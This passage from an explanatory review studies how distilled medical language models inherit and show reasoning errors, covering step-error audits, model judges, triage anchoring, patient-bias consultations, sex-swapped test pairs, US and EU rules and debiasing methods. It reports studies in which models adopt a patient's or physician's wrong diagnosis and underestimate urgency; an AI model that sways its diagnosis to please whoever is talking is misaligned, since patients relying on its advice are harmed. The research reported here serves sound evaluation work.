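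Some of the medical errors may still be copied from the teacher. *MedCoach* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) warns that students can preserve or exaggerate faulty steps in a teacher's reasoning. One false claim in the training traces about a common drug could turn up in the student's answers to dozens of test questions. Jiang and colleagues compared error rates and did not trace individual false claims back to the training data. Their results show that copying the teacher's overall error rate can't produce a rate of 50%, but not how many of the individual errors were new.

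A developer's next step depends on the source of the student's errors. A more accurate teacher should reduce copied errors, but may do nothing about errors that come from imitating explanations the student can't support.

### Steps that propose a diagnosis

Jiang and colleagues sorted the steps by their role in the reasoning, using keywords such as "could be" to identify steps that propose or weigh diagnoses. The error rate for those steps rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. For steps with other roles, such as ruling out options or stating facts, it rose by 16 to 20 percentage points.

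Proposing a diagnosis probably takes more knowledge than the other roles, because the model must connect several findings to a disease and compare it with alternatives. In the faulty steps, the model often named the right kind of disease but overstated the link between a finding and a diagnosis, or wrongly ruled out an alternative.

Much of the difference between roles may come from showing the judge the correct answer. A judge shown that the patient has heart block may mark "this could be a seizure" as an error, even though a seizure is reasonable to consider. When Kimi-K2.6 judged the steps without the answer and was instructed not to penalise considering an alternative, the error rate for diagnostic steps rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, which was not statistically reliable. The overall rise barely shrank under the same conditions, so the general decline in reasoning is much better supported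 than the claim that diagnostic steps worsened most.

### Why accuracy, calibration and hedging gave no warning

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from questions the original student had nearly got right. Suppose that in 64 attempts it chose one wrong option 30 times, the correct option 26 times and the others 8 times. If training moves three of those attempts from that wrong option to the correct one, the correct option becomes the most common answer.

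Distillation corrected the student's majority answer on 159 questions and made a correct one wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had received the second-most votes before distillation. The average share of votes for the correct option rose by less than 5 points, but majority-vote accuracy rose by more than 9. Across all the questions where the correct option had been second, the student's majority answers improved, but its step-error rate rose by 19.3 points.

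Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so a well-calibrated model is correct on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The distilled student's calibration error fell from 0.096 to 0.034, but this measures only its confidence in the chosen option. The student's confidence in option D can be well calibrated even if its reasoning about the kidney is wrong.

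Hedging words were no more help. Their overall frequency barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42 on the measure Jiang and colleagues used. Hedged steps were still more likely to contain an error, by about 25 points in the original student's traces and 23 points in the distilled student's.

Suppose that 40% of steps contain a hedging word in both cases. The reported overall rates would then imply roughly these error rates:

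| | Without a hedging word | With a hedging word |
|---|---|---|
| Original student | 21% | 45% |
| Distilled student | 41% | 64% |

An unhedged statement from the distilled student would be almost as unreliable as a hedged one from the original student. A clinician who had learned to trust the original student's unhedged statements would see no reason to distrust the distilled student's.

### How far to trust a model judge

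Kimi-K2.6 was stricter than both clinicians, especially on the teacher's traces. Model judges can also be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether models expressed appropriate uncertainty. All four of its model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on 50 responses. Agreement among the judges did not mean they were right, and adding judges did not bring the verdict closer to the clinicians'.

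A judge that works well for one task may not work for another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. A developer therefore can't use a judge's good record on medical summaries as evidence that it can detect false exclusions.

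Clinicians also disagree with one another, so the way a study combines their opinions can change how well an LLM judge appears to perform. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that one judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

The answer key can also mislead a judge. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, traced the original sources of 63 MedQA test questions that OpenAI's o1 had answered incorrectly. They found that 14 were missing a figure needed for the answer and 12 had ambiguities that the sources had since corrected.

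One of the ambiguous questions describes an infant with a heart murmur and trouble feeding. The answer in the key is a chromosomal deletion, but the sign that distinguishes it from the effects of alcohol in pregnancy appears only in the corrected version of the question. A judge given the MedQA key could mark a reasonable argument for alcohol as the cause as false. The 26 flawed questions are only 2% of the test, and the same questions appear before and after distillation, so they can't explain the rise in the Jiang audit. They matter more when a developer wants the absolute error rate.

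Liu and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to find false claims in traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, another distilled student. GPT-5-mini found about 2.5 factual errors per MedQA trace. A physician reviewed 100 claims from their three medical tests and agreed with 96% of its labels. This agreement is reassuring about the errors GPT-5-mini flagged, but doesn't show how many it missed.

Giving the judge a better reference may help. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) supplies expert-written reasoning for each question, so the judge can compare a trace with more than the correct option. But experts have to write the reasoning first, which limits the number of questions.

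### A small audit before release

Jiang and colleagues recommend that developers who show a distilled model's traces to users report a small audit of the reasoning along with its accuracy. Their experience suggests a practical procedure:

1. Choose about 200 questions that were not in the training data, and generate traces from the teacher and from the student before and after distillation.
2. Split all the traces by the same rule, mix the steps and hide which model wrote them.
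3. Have a model judge label every step, with and without the correct answer in its prompt.
4. Give two clinicians a random sample of steps from each model, including some that the judge called correct or uncertain.
5. Report the change in the step-error rate for each question, and repeat the calculation with all uncertain steps counted first as correct and then as errors.

With 200 questions, the margin of error on the average rise would be about 4 points, judging by the intervals that Jiang and colleagues obtained with 500. A sample of 200 would easily detect the 16-point rise in Qwen3-8B but might miss the 3.9-point average rise in Qwen3-14B. If the clinicians reviewed 300 steps per model, the margin would be about 7 points, assuming error rates similar to those in the Jiang audit. These margins exclude variation between training runs.

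The report should separate serious errors from minor ones. The step-error rate counts a slightly wrong incubation period and a tenfold overdose equally, so a fall in the rate could hide an increase in dangerous advice. Clinicians can grade each error's severity while they label the steps.

The audit should also include matched cases from the teacher's bias profile, because a trace that diagnoses a seizure solely from a history of epilepsy can still have a step-error rate of zero.

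## How biased reasoning shows in medical advice

In a consultation, findings emerge gradually, whereas an exam question presents them all at once. The patient describes a complaint, someone judges its urgency, more questions and tests follow, and the patient leaves with a diagnosis and advice. A student model that settles on its first impression could misjudge the urgency, stop asking questions too early or accept the patient's own theory. Three studies from 2026 tested models at these points. They show which errors a teacher could pass on, but none compared a distilled student with its teacher to establish whether the student had inherited them.

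### The first complaint

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on triage, in which emergency staff decide how quickly each patient needs care. The models rated patients on the five-level Emergency Severity Index, where 1 is the most urgent. The researchers used language models to turn 425 emergency cases into nurse-patient conversations, and two emergency clinicians wrote 50 more. Each model first saw the opening four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), then saw longer and longer portions of the conversation, and gave a level each time.

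The study measures agreement with the correct levels by quadratic weighted kappa:

$$
\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}
$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of patients at true level $i$ whom the model put at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. Mistaking level 1 for level 5 counts 16 times as much as mistaking it for level 2.

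| Model | Complete written record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

No model did reliably better after the whole conversation than after four turns, and both Qwen models did significantly worse. Deleting the opening turns lowered agreement at the first checkpoint by up to 0.21, while deleting later ones made almost no difference.

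In another test, the models could wait for more of the conversation before choosing a level, but most chose early. Three emergency clinicians waited longer on the same 50 conversations and had agreement scores of 0.89 to 0.94, compared with 0.295 for the best model. The conversations therefore contained enough information for a good decision.

Claude and GPT could also find that information. When Srirag and colleagues asked them to list warning signs from the later turns, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 in each of the most urgent simulated cases. Yet in the four open models, the typical probability of the correct level fell by a factor of roughly two to six as the conversation went on. Ignoring the later turns would not cause this drop. These models may instead have become more confident in the level they already favoured, but the study did not examine their internal activity.

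Turning on the models' built-in reasoning did not solve the problem. All six models also underestimated the urgency of level 1 cases, which is the most dangerous error in triage. They did better on the clinicians' conversations, with final agreement between 0.48 and 0.63, but again did not reliably improve in the later turns.

A teacher model with this habit would write triage traces that judge urgency from the opening complaint, and the answer filter would keep the traces where that shortcut happened to give the right answer.

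### Asking for more information

A model that chats with patients or orders tests also has to decide what information to seek. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds: a first outpatient visit, a hospital work-up, and a final stage with genetic results and the full treatment history. The model could request one item at a time and decided when to stop and give a diagnosis and treatment plan.

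| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Fully correct diagnoses | 48.7% | not reported | 41.6% |

In the last round, many models stopped after one or two requests, without looking at the genetic results that decide the treatment. Overall accuracy averaged 56%, ranging from 40% for Llama 3.3 70B to 68% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models that obtained more of the available information tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.69), although better models may be better at both gathering information and answering correctly.

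Braitsch and colleagues also report strong anchoring. When the first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, 66% of the final diagnoses were too. But 51% of initially correct diagnoses also lost full marks by the end, mainly because the last round required a more exact answer. In one case, most models correctly moved from a bone marrow disorder to acute myeloid leukaemia but failed to name the full subtype, which looks more like missing detail than anchoring.

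The 32 models include DeepSeek-V3.2, the teacher in the Jiang audit, but the study does not test any student trained on that model's traces. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that models ask for too little information partly because they learn mostly from complete cases. Distillation on exam questions would add to this problem, since the teacher never has to request a finding. Training on trajectories could teach a student to ask, but if the teacher stops after two requests, the student will learn to stop there too.

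### A patient who has already decided

Many patients arrive with their own idea of what is wrong. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) turned the 1,273 MedQA test questions into consultations in which GPT-4o-mini played the patient. In the standard version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong options, stressed the findings that fitted it and played down the others, without leaving any out. After three rounds, the consulted model chose an answer.

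The first three columns of figures show each model's accuracy in per cent and its fall in percentage points. For the last column, a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and chose the answer instead.

| Model holding the conversation | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Fall | Fall when o1-mini chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 39.0 | 14.8 |
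| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 7.0 | 5.5 |

Under pressure, ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than random guessing, and 81% of its errors matched the patient's belief, so it gave the patient's wrong answer in about 61% of all consultations. Zuo and colleagues compare the share of matching errors with a chance rate of one third, but that baseline is too low. They chose the most misleading wrong option as the patient's belief, so the model would probably pick it in more than a third of its errors even with a neutral patient. This problem doesn't affect the measured drops in accuracy.

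Telling the models to watch for bias, consider every possibility, or separate objective facts from the patient's opinions changed accuracy by −7.0 to +7.8 points. Handing the decision to o1-mini helped the weaker models much more, partly because o1-mini is better at medicine. But the last column shows that the patient's influence remained in the transcript. o1-mini's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points when it held the conversation itself, but by 5.5 to 14.8 points when it judged conversations other models had held.

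*Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) describes one of the six models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, as distilled from larger models. If Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of those larger models, the student was swayed by the patient much more than its teacher was. Flash's smaller size could explain the difference without any inherited bias, and Zuo and colleagues had no version of Flash from before distillation to compare it with.

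All six models are old, and the simulated patient was unusually stubborn and fluent in medical terms. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested nine models, including much newer ones, with three turns of pressure from a patient. On average, the models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's belief 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% when the belief was close to the correct diagnosis. Some patients believed they had a disease the researchers had invented. Gemma-3-27B adopted that diagnosis in 50% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

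A model that resists persuasion by patients may still be persuaded by doctors. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested how models respond to a physician's wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to adopt the answer when the physician was a specialist in the field.

### One case in two versions

To see what such a bias does to advice, take an invented patient. A 54-year-old has had pressure under the breastbone, nausea and sweating for 90 minutes. The patient smokes, has had reflux before and has slept badly since a divorce. Two versions of the case differ only in the words for the patient's sex, and a biased student might respond like this:

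| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses, most likely first | Heart attack, reflux, clot in the lung | Panic attack, reflux, heart attack |
| Tests | Heart tracing within 10 minutes, repeated blood tests for heart damage | Heart tracing if the pain continues |
| Urgency | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Advice | Stay for monitoring | Go home, see the family doctor this week |

Every statement in the woman's trace could be true. Divorce is stressful, panic attacks cause nausea and sweating, and reflux can feel like pressure in the chest, so a step-by-step audit might find no error. The error is that the model gives the divorce much more weight for a woman than for a man.

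Physicians should decide before the test which outputs ought to match. Heart attacks are more common in men at 54, so slightly different probabilities for the man and the woman could be reasonable, but both patients still need an immediate ECG.

For scoring, the developer can calculate the bias score pair by pair, with the formula that Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, applied to depression risk:

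$$
\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-v_i)
$$

In the heart example, $u_i$ is 1 if the model orders an immediate tracing for the woman in pair $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $v_i$ is defined the same way for the man. Ahsan and colleagues removed every mention of sex from 1,000 hospital summaries and then set the patient's sex by changing the model's internal activity. In one of their examples, the model found no direct sign of depression risk in the male patient, but listed the female patient's anxiety, alcohol withdrawal and eviction as reasons for concern.

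Suppose the developer runs 500 pairs with these results:

| | Man gets a tracing | Man does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman gets a tracing** | 410 | 15 |
| **Woman does not** | 50 | 25 |

The score is (15 − 50) / 500 = −0.07, so out of every 100 women, about seven fewer get the test. Only the 65 pairs with different answers affect the score. If $b$ and $c$ are the two kinds of differing pair, the 95% margin of error is

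$$
\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1.96}{500}\sqrt{65-\frac{35^2}{500}} \approx 0.031
$$

The formula for independent answers would have given 0.039. A few of the 65 differences will be random, but random changes should go in both directions about equally. They therefore add to the number of differing pairs without changing the score much.

The developer should score the rank of the heart attack and the urgency level separately. The average difference in urgency can hide large errors, so the developer should also count the pairs in which one patient drops from level 2 to level 3 or below.

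The same 500 cases can test anchoring if the second version keeps the patient's sex and adds "the doctor who saw the patient this morning thought it was a panic attack". In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students real cases with a distracting detail at the beginning, at the end or not at all. One such detail was that a man with cirrhosis of the liver had once had prostate cancer. The students' average accuracy score was 0.27 without the detail, 0.17 with it at the end and 0.11 with it at the beginning. They also read faster when it came at the beginning. The difference in accuracy between beginning and end was not statistically reliable, and the students had been told to work quickly. Still, using all three versions in the anchoring test would separate the effect of the detail from the effect of putting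 it first.

Some cases should include a correct guess, because a test with only wrong guesses would make a model that ignored every colleague look ideal. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compares how often a model that was wrong accepts a clinician's correct argument with how often a model that was right accepts a plausible wrong one.

### What clinicians do with an explanation

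A clinician normally sees only one version of a case, so they can't see whether the advice would change if the patient were a man instead of a woman. They can still check the reasoning, but it often reads well even when the answer is wrong. Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the reasoning traces of 17 models on a scale designed for doctors' case notes. It rated 91% of the traces as high-quality reasoning, although average accuracy across the study was 56%. Claude may have overrated the models from its own family, but even the lowest-rated model averaged above the threshold for high quality.

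People follow confident suggestions from software even without an explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

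Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found some benefit from explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI, with GPT-4's diagnosis alone, with a list of five possible diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw only a diagnosis.

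In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with wrong step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time when it came with a wrong brief output. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors, although GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, which is a small sample. Part of the overall benefit of the reasoning came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 cases with it and 15 without it.

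The list of alternatives had the worst result, with radiologists following its top diagnosis 80% of the time when both that diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 answers and changed 23 from right to wrong. The table covers the cases where the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

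| | Physician thought a source supported the AI | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
| AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 | 23 of 25 |

The physicians rated the sources after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them. The table therefore doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds, but it does show that checking the sources didn't protect them in 15 of 23 cases.

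A model's stated confidence is also a poor warning of biased reasoning. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, models given a misleading hint from an authority were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. Statistical analysis found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those of physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but physicians could have adopted a few of the chatbot's errors without changing how the notes looked on average.

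None of these experiments used errors caused by anchoring or a patient's sex. Such errors may be harder to catch than a false fact, because a reader who checks the woman's trace will find every statement true.

### The same error in several products

A hospital's triage tool, a family doctor's AI assistant and a patient's phone app could all run on student models trained on the same teacher model's reasoning. If the teacher underestimates the likelihood of heart attacks in women, all three could give the same woman bad advice, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

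Suppose two products each misdiagnose 10% of patients. The chance that both are wrong about the same patient is

$$
P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)
$$

where $p$ is the error rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors ($\rho = 0$) it is 1%. With $\rho = 0.5$ it is 5.5%. If each patient has only two possible diagnoses, the products agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Independent products would then be wrong in 1.2% of the cases where they agree, and correlated ones in 6.0%. Neither product has become less accurate, but a matching answer is worth much less.

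The six triage models agreed with one another more than with the correct levels, and Srirag and colleagues warn that combining the models' votes could make the anchoring worse. The models come from four developers and have no known common teacher, so their shared errors may come from similar training text or from the task itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that accurate models also tend to share wrong answers.

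No one has yet tested how a common teacher affects medical products. The closest evidence is the experiment by Tang and Yen, in which one teacher's attitude to harm shifted students from two model families in the same direction. To test this in medicine, researchers could train several base models on traces from each of two teachers. If students of the same teacher fail on the same patients more often than students of different teachers, the teacher is a source of shared error.

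A buyer who wants a real second opinion would need to know which teacher each product learned from.

### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law requires exempt software to support a health professional and let them independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

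The FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends disclosing the intended users, the inputs and their quality, and a plain-language account of the methods, data sources, validation and limitations, according to an article in the National Law Review. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* also lists relevant patient information, including what is unknown. A developer could reasonably name the teacher model under methods or data sources, but the recommendations don't specifically mention it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not address AI.

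Covington also reports the FDA's view that a clinician may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is time-critical. An emergency triage tool would therefore probably be regulated as a device, although the FDA has not defined "time-critical". The exemption doesn't cover software for patients either, and existing device policies apply to that software if it meets the definition of a device.

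The European Union has no similar exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Its Medical Device Regulation requires outside assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and the AI Act treats AI that needs this assessment as high-risk. Article 13 of the Act requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that describe their accuracy, limitations and known risks. The developer's technical file must describe the origin of the training data and any pre-trained models from other companies, but the file is for regulators and assessors, and clinicians don't normally see it. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, and the European Commission has proposed a later date.

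The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models come closer to requiring developers to name the teacher. Makers of these models must publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's 2025 template for the summary covers whether they used AI-generated data, including through distillation, and which models produced it. But the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that fine-tunes another company's model as a new provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on 20,000 traces takes far less, so a typical clinical developer would not have to publish the summary.

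Both regulatory systems rely heavily on a professional who can judge the software's output. A clinician can review the basis of a recommendation for a woman and still have no way to know that the software would have recommended an electrocardiogram for a man with the same symptoms. Only results from paired cases would show this, and neither the FDA's recommended disclosures nor Article 13 specifically includes them.

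## Reducing inherited bias

Developers can try to reduce a student model's bias by changing the teacher's reasoning traces, the training data, the training method or how people use the finished model. No published study appears to have shown that a clinical student model inherited its teacher's cognitive or demographic bias, so none has shown that a remedy removes it. The available evidence comes from tests on puzzles, from medical models whose bias had another source, and from clinical student models tested only on accuracy or reasoning quality.

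| Where it acts | Remedy | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's traces | Prompt the teacher to look for contrary evidence | Confirmation bias, in puzzles |
| Teacher's traces | Paraphrase them or mix several teachers | Hidden preferences, such as a favourite animal |
| Training data | Reward answers that don't change with the patient's race or sex | Demographic bias, in medical questions |
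| Training data | Check the reasoning against a medical knowledge graph | Accuracy |
| Training data | Give diagnostic arguments a fixed structure | Accuracy and quality of reasoning |
| Training method | Estimate the student's errors, distil in steps or start from the teacher's weights | Teacher error and spurious cues, mostly in classifiers |
| Use | Add a debiasing prompt | Cognitive and demographic bias |
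| Use | Add a dissenter to a panel of models | Accuracy and premature agreement |

### Teaching a model to test its own guess

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason asked 29 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that the numbers increase. People could propose other triples and learn whether each one fitted. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12 would learn little from being told that it fitted. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule, and they had proposed triples that contradicted their own guess more often than the others had.

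*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the task for language models, using 16 rules in 80 test games. In each of 45 rounds, the model states its current guess, proposes a triple and learns whether the triple fits the rule. In one example, the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even. The model guesses that the last two numbers must be equal. It tries 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, learns that both fit, and keeps its guess. The triple 2, 4, 6 would also have fit, but it would have refuted the guess because its last two numbers differ.

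They measured confirmation bias with Wason's ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests:

$$
\text{I:C} = \frac{\text{tests that contradict the model's current guess}}{\text{tests that fit it}}
$$

The score is the number of tests in which a model contradicts its guess divided by the number in which it doesn't, so a model that does so in 9 of 45 tests scores 9 / 36 = 0.25. A lower score means more confirmation bias. Wason's six successful participants averaged 1.79 and the others averaged 0.24. The six reasoning models in the new study scored between 0.14 and 0.66.

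The researchers then tried two prompts based on methods that help people. Think-in-Opposites is an instruction to pick one feature of the example and test a triple that is "opposite with respect to that feature". With Dual-Goal, the model must find two rules, one for triples that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and one for triples that don't, called MED, so a triple that doesn't fit the hidden rule counts as progress on the second rule.

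| Share of games in which the model found the rule | No added prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with reasoning turned on | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, averages the results for the two prompts and covers only the reasoning models. Without reasoning, Dual-Goal made the models worse.

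More disconfirming tests didn't always help. When the researchers listed the possible rules in advance, Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%. The ratio also has a weakness that matters in medicine, because a test that fits a guess can still refute it. For example, when a doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a blood test for heart damage, a normal result counts against the diagnosis. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection but kept Wason's measure because most of their hidden rules are broad.

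### Students trained on the better tests

Jhaveri and colleagues next tested whether a student could learn this habit and use it without the prompt. The teacher played 1,600 training games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. The student trained on the same games with the ordinary prompt, learning to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and proposed triple in each round. The games provided 72,000 examples, including rounds from games the teacher never solved. The test games used different rules.

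In the table, † marks a statistically reliable improvement over the same model before training. The last column comes from a different puzzle, the Blicket test.

| Student | Source of the traces | Rules found | I:C | Blicket puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21% | 0.15 | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, with the prompt | 35% | 0.31† | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, no prompt | 44%† | 0.22 | 36% |
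| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with the prompt | 59%† | 0.38† | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 41% | 0.14 | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, with the prompt | 64%† | 0.33† | 77%† |

The last row is the clearest evidence that distillation can pass on a good habit. The teacher was the same model with an extra instruction rather than a stronger model, yet the student found far more rules and tested its guesses more critically. It learned this useful behavior from the effects of a prompt it never saw, just as the rare-disease student learned to invent a "ground truth".

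Without the prompt, the larger teacher made the small student much more successful but didn't reliably change its ratio. A developer who switches to a stronger teacher could similarly get better answers but keep most of the bias. The prompt seems to have added another 15 points, but with 80 games the margin of error on that difference is also about 15 points.

Psychologists designed the Blicket test to study how children work out causes. The player has to find out which objects switch on a machine, and whether it takes any of them, all of them or exactly one. Only the 32-billion-parameter student improved reliably. The prompt alone did better, raising the untrained model's score to 86%. The trained student scored 85% with the prompt.

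The pattern was the opposite in mathematics. The models attempted hard competition problems and could retry up to five times when told that an answer was wrong. The small student that had learned from its own prompted games eventually solved 60% of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, up from 33% before training, a difference of only eight problems. Its score on a second set, Beyond AIME, rose from 30% to 40%. The larger student's gains, from 73% to 80% on AIME 2025 and from 52% to 54% on Beyond AIME, could easily be chance. These scores include problems solved at the first attempt, so they don't measure self-correction alone.

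Nobody has tested whether the habit carries over to diagnosis. Tests in the puzzles are free and always give correct feedback, whereas a scan costs money and can mislead. A diagnosis also has no clear opposite to test, the same problem that led Jhaveri and colleagues to leave Dual-Goal out of the Blicket experiment. In the mathematics test, the model was told it was wrong only when it was, so the results don't show whether it would also give up correct answers, as the chemistry student model often did.

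In a clinical version of the prompt, the developer could ask the teacher to name the finding that would count most strongly against its leading diagnosis, and to request it next. For the patient with epilepsy who collapses, that would be the ECG. The developer would also have to check that the teacher doesn't start ordering unnecessary tests.

### Counterfactual-fairness training

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, tried to remove demographic bias directly. A model is counterfactually fair if its answer stays the same when only the patient's race, sex or similar attribute changes. Their method trains a model towards this in four steps:

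1. A teacher model, Gemini, answers a medical question that doesn't mention the patient's demographics.
2. The teacher adds a randomly chosen race, ethnicity or gender to the question without changing its meaning.
3. The model under training answers the new version twice.
4. Software compares both answers with the teacher's original answer, and the one closer in meaning becomes the preferred answer.

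The model then trains on about 1,500 such questions with a method called SimPO, whose loss for one question is

$$
-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)
$$

Here $x$ is the question with demographics, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives each answer. Dividing by the number of tokens stops length from determining the result. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ is the lead the preferred answer should have over the other.

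Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and the average log-probability per token is −1.0 for the preferred answer and −1.2 for the rejected one. The preferred answer leads by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, just short of the target of 0.5, and the loss is 0.74. If training moves the averages to −0.8 and −1.4, the lead grows to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the loss falls to 0.40.

Poulain and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pain treatment, referrals, imaging and triage. Before training, the medical model OpenBioLLM's probability of recommending imaging differed between groups by more than 15 percentage points on 6 of 10 questions, and by 35 points on one. After training, the differences in referral and imaging shrank in every model, and the remaining differences in triage could be explained by chance. Accuracy on 500 biomedical questions barely changed.

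The method worked almost as well when each model acted as its own teacher. This makes sense, because a model that favours one group has no basis for doing so when the question names no group. A developer could apply the same idea to distillation by removing irrelevant mentions of race and sex from cases before the teacher writes its reasoning. Nobody appears to have tested whether students trained on the resulting reasoning are less biased.

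All of these models are now old, and the method has other limits. Someone has to remove questions where demographics should change the answer, such as those about pregnancy. Software that compares meaning can miss a small but decisive difference, such as the one between "give morphine" and "do not give morphine". Poulain and colleagues measured bias as the largest difference between any two groups, a measure that also shrinks when a model's answers become less random.

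Two medical training methods published in 2026, MedCoach and Toulmin-guided training, focus on facts and argument structure instead. Neither was tested for demographic or cognitive bias.

### MedCoach

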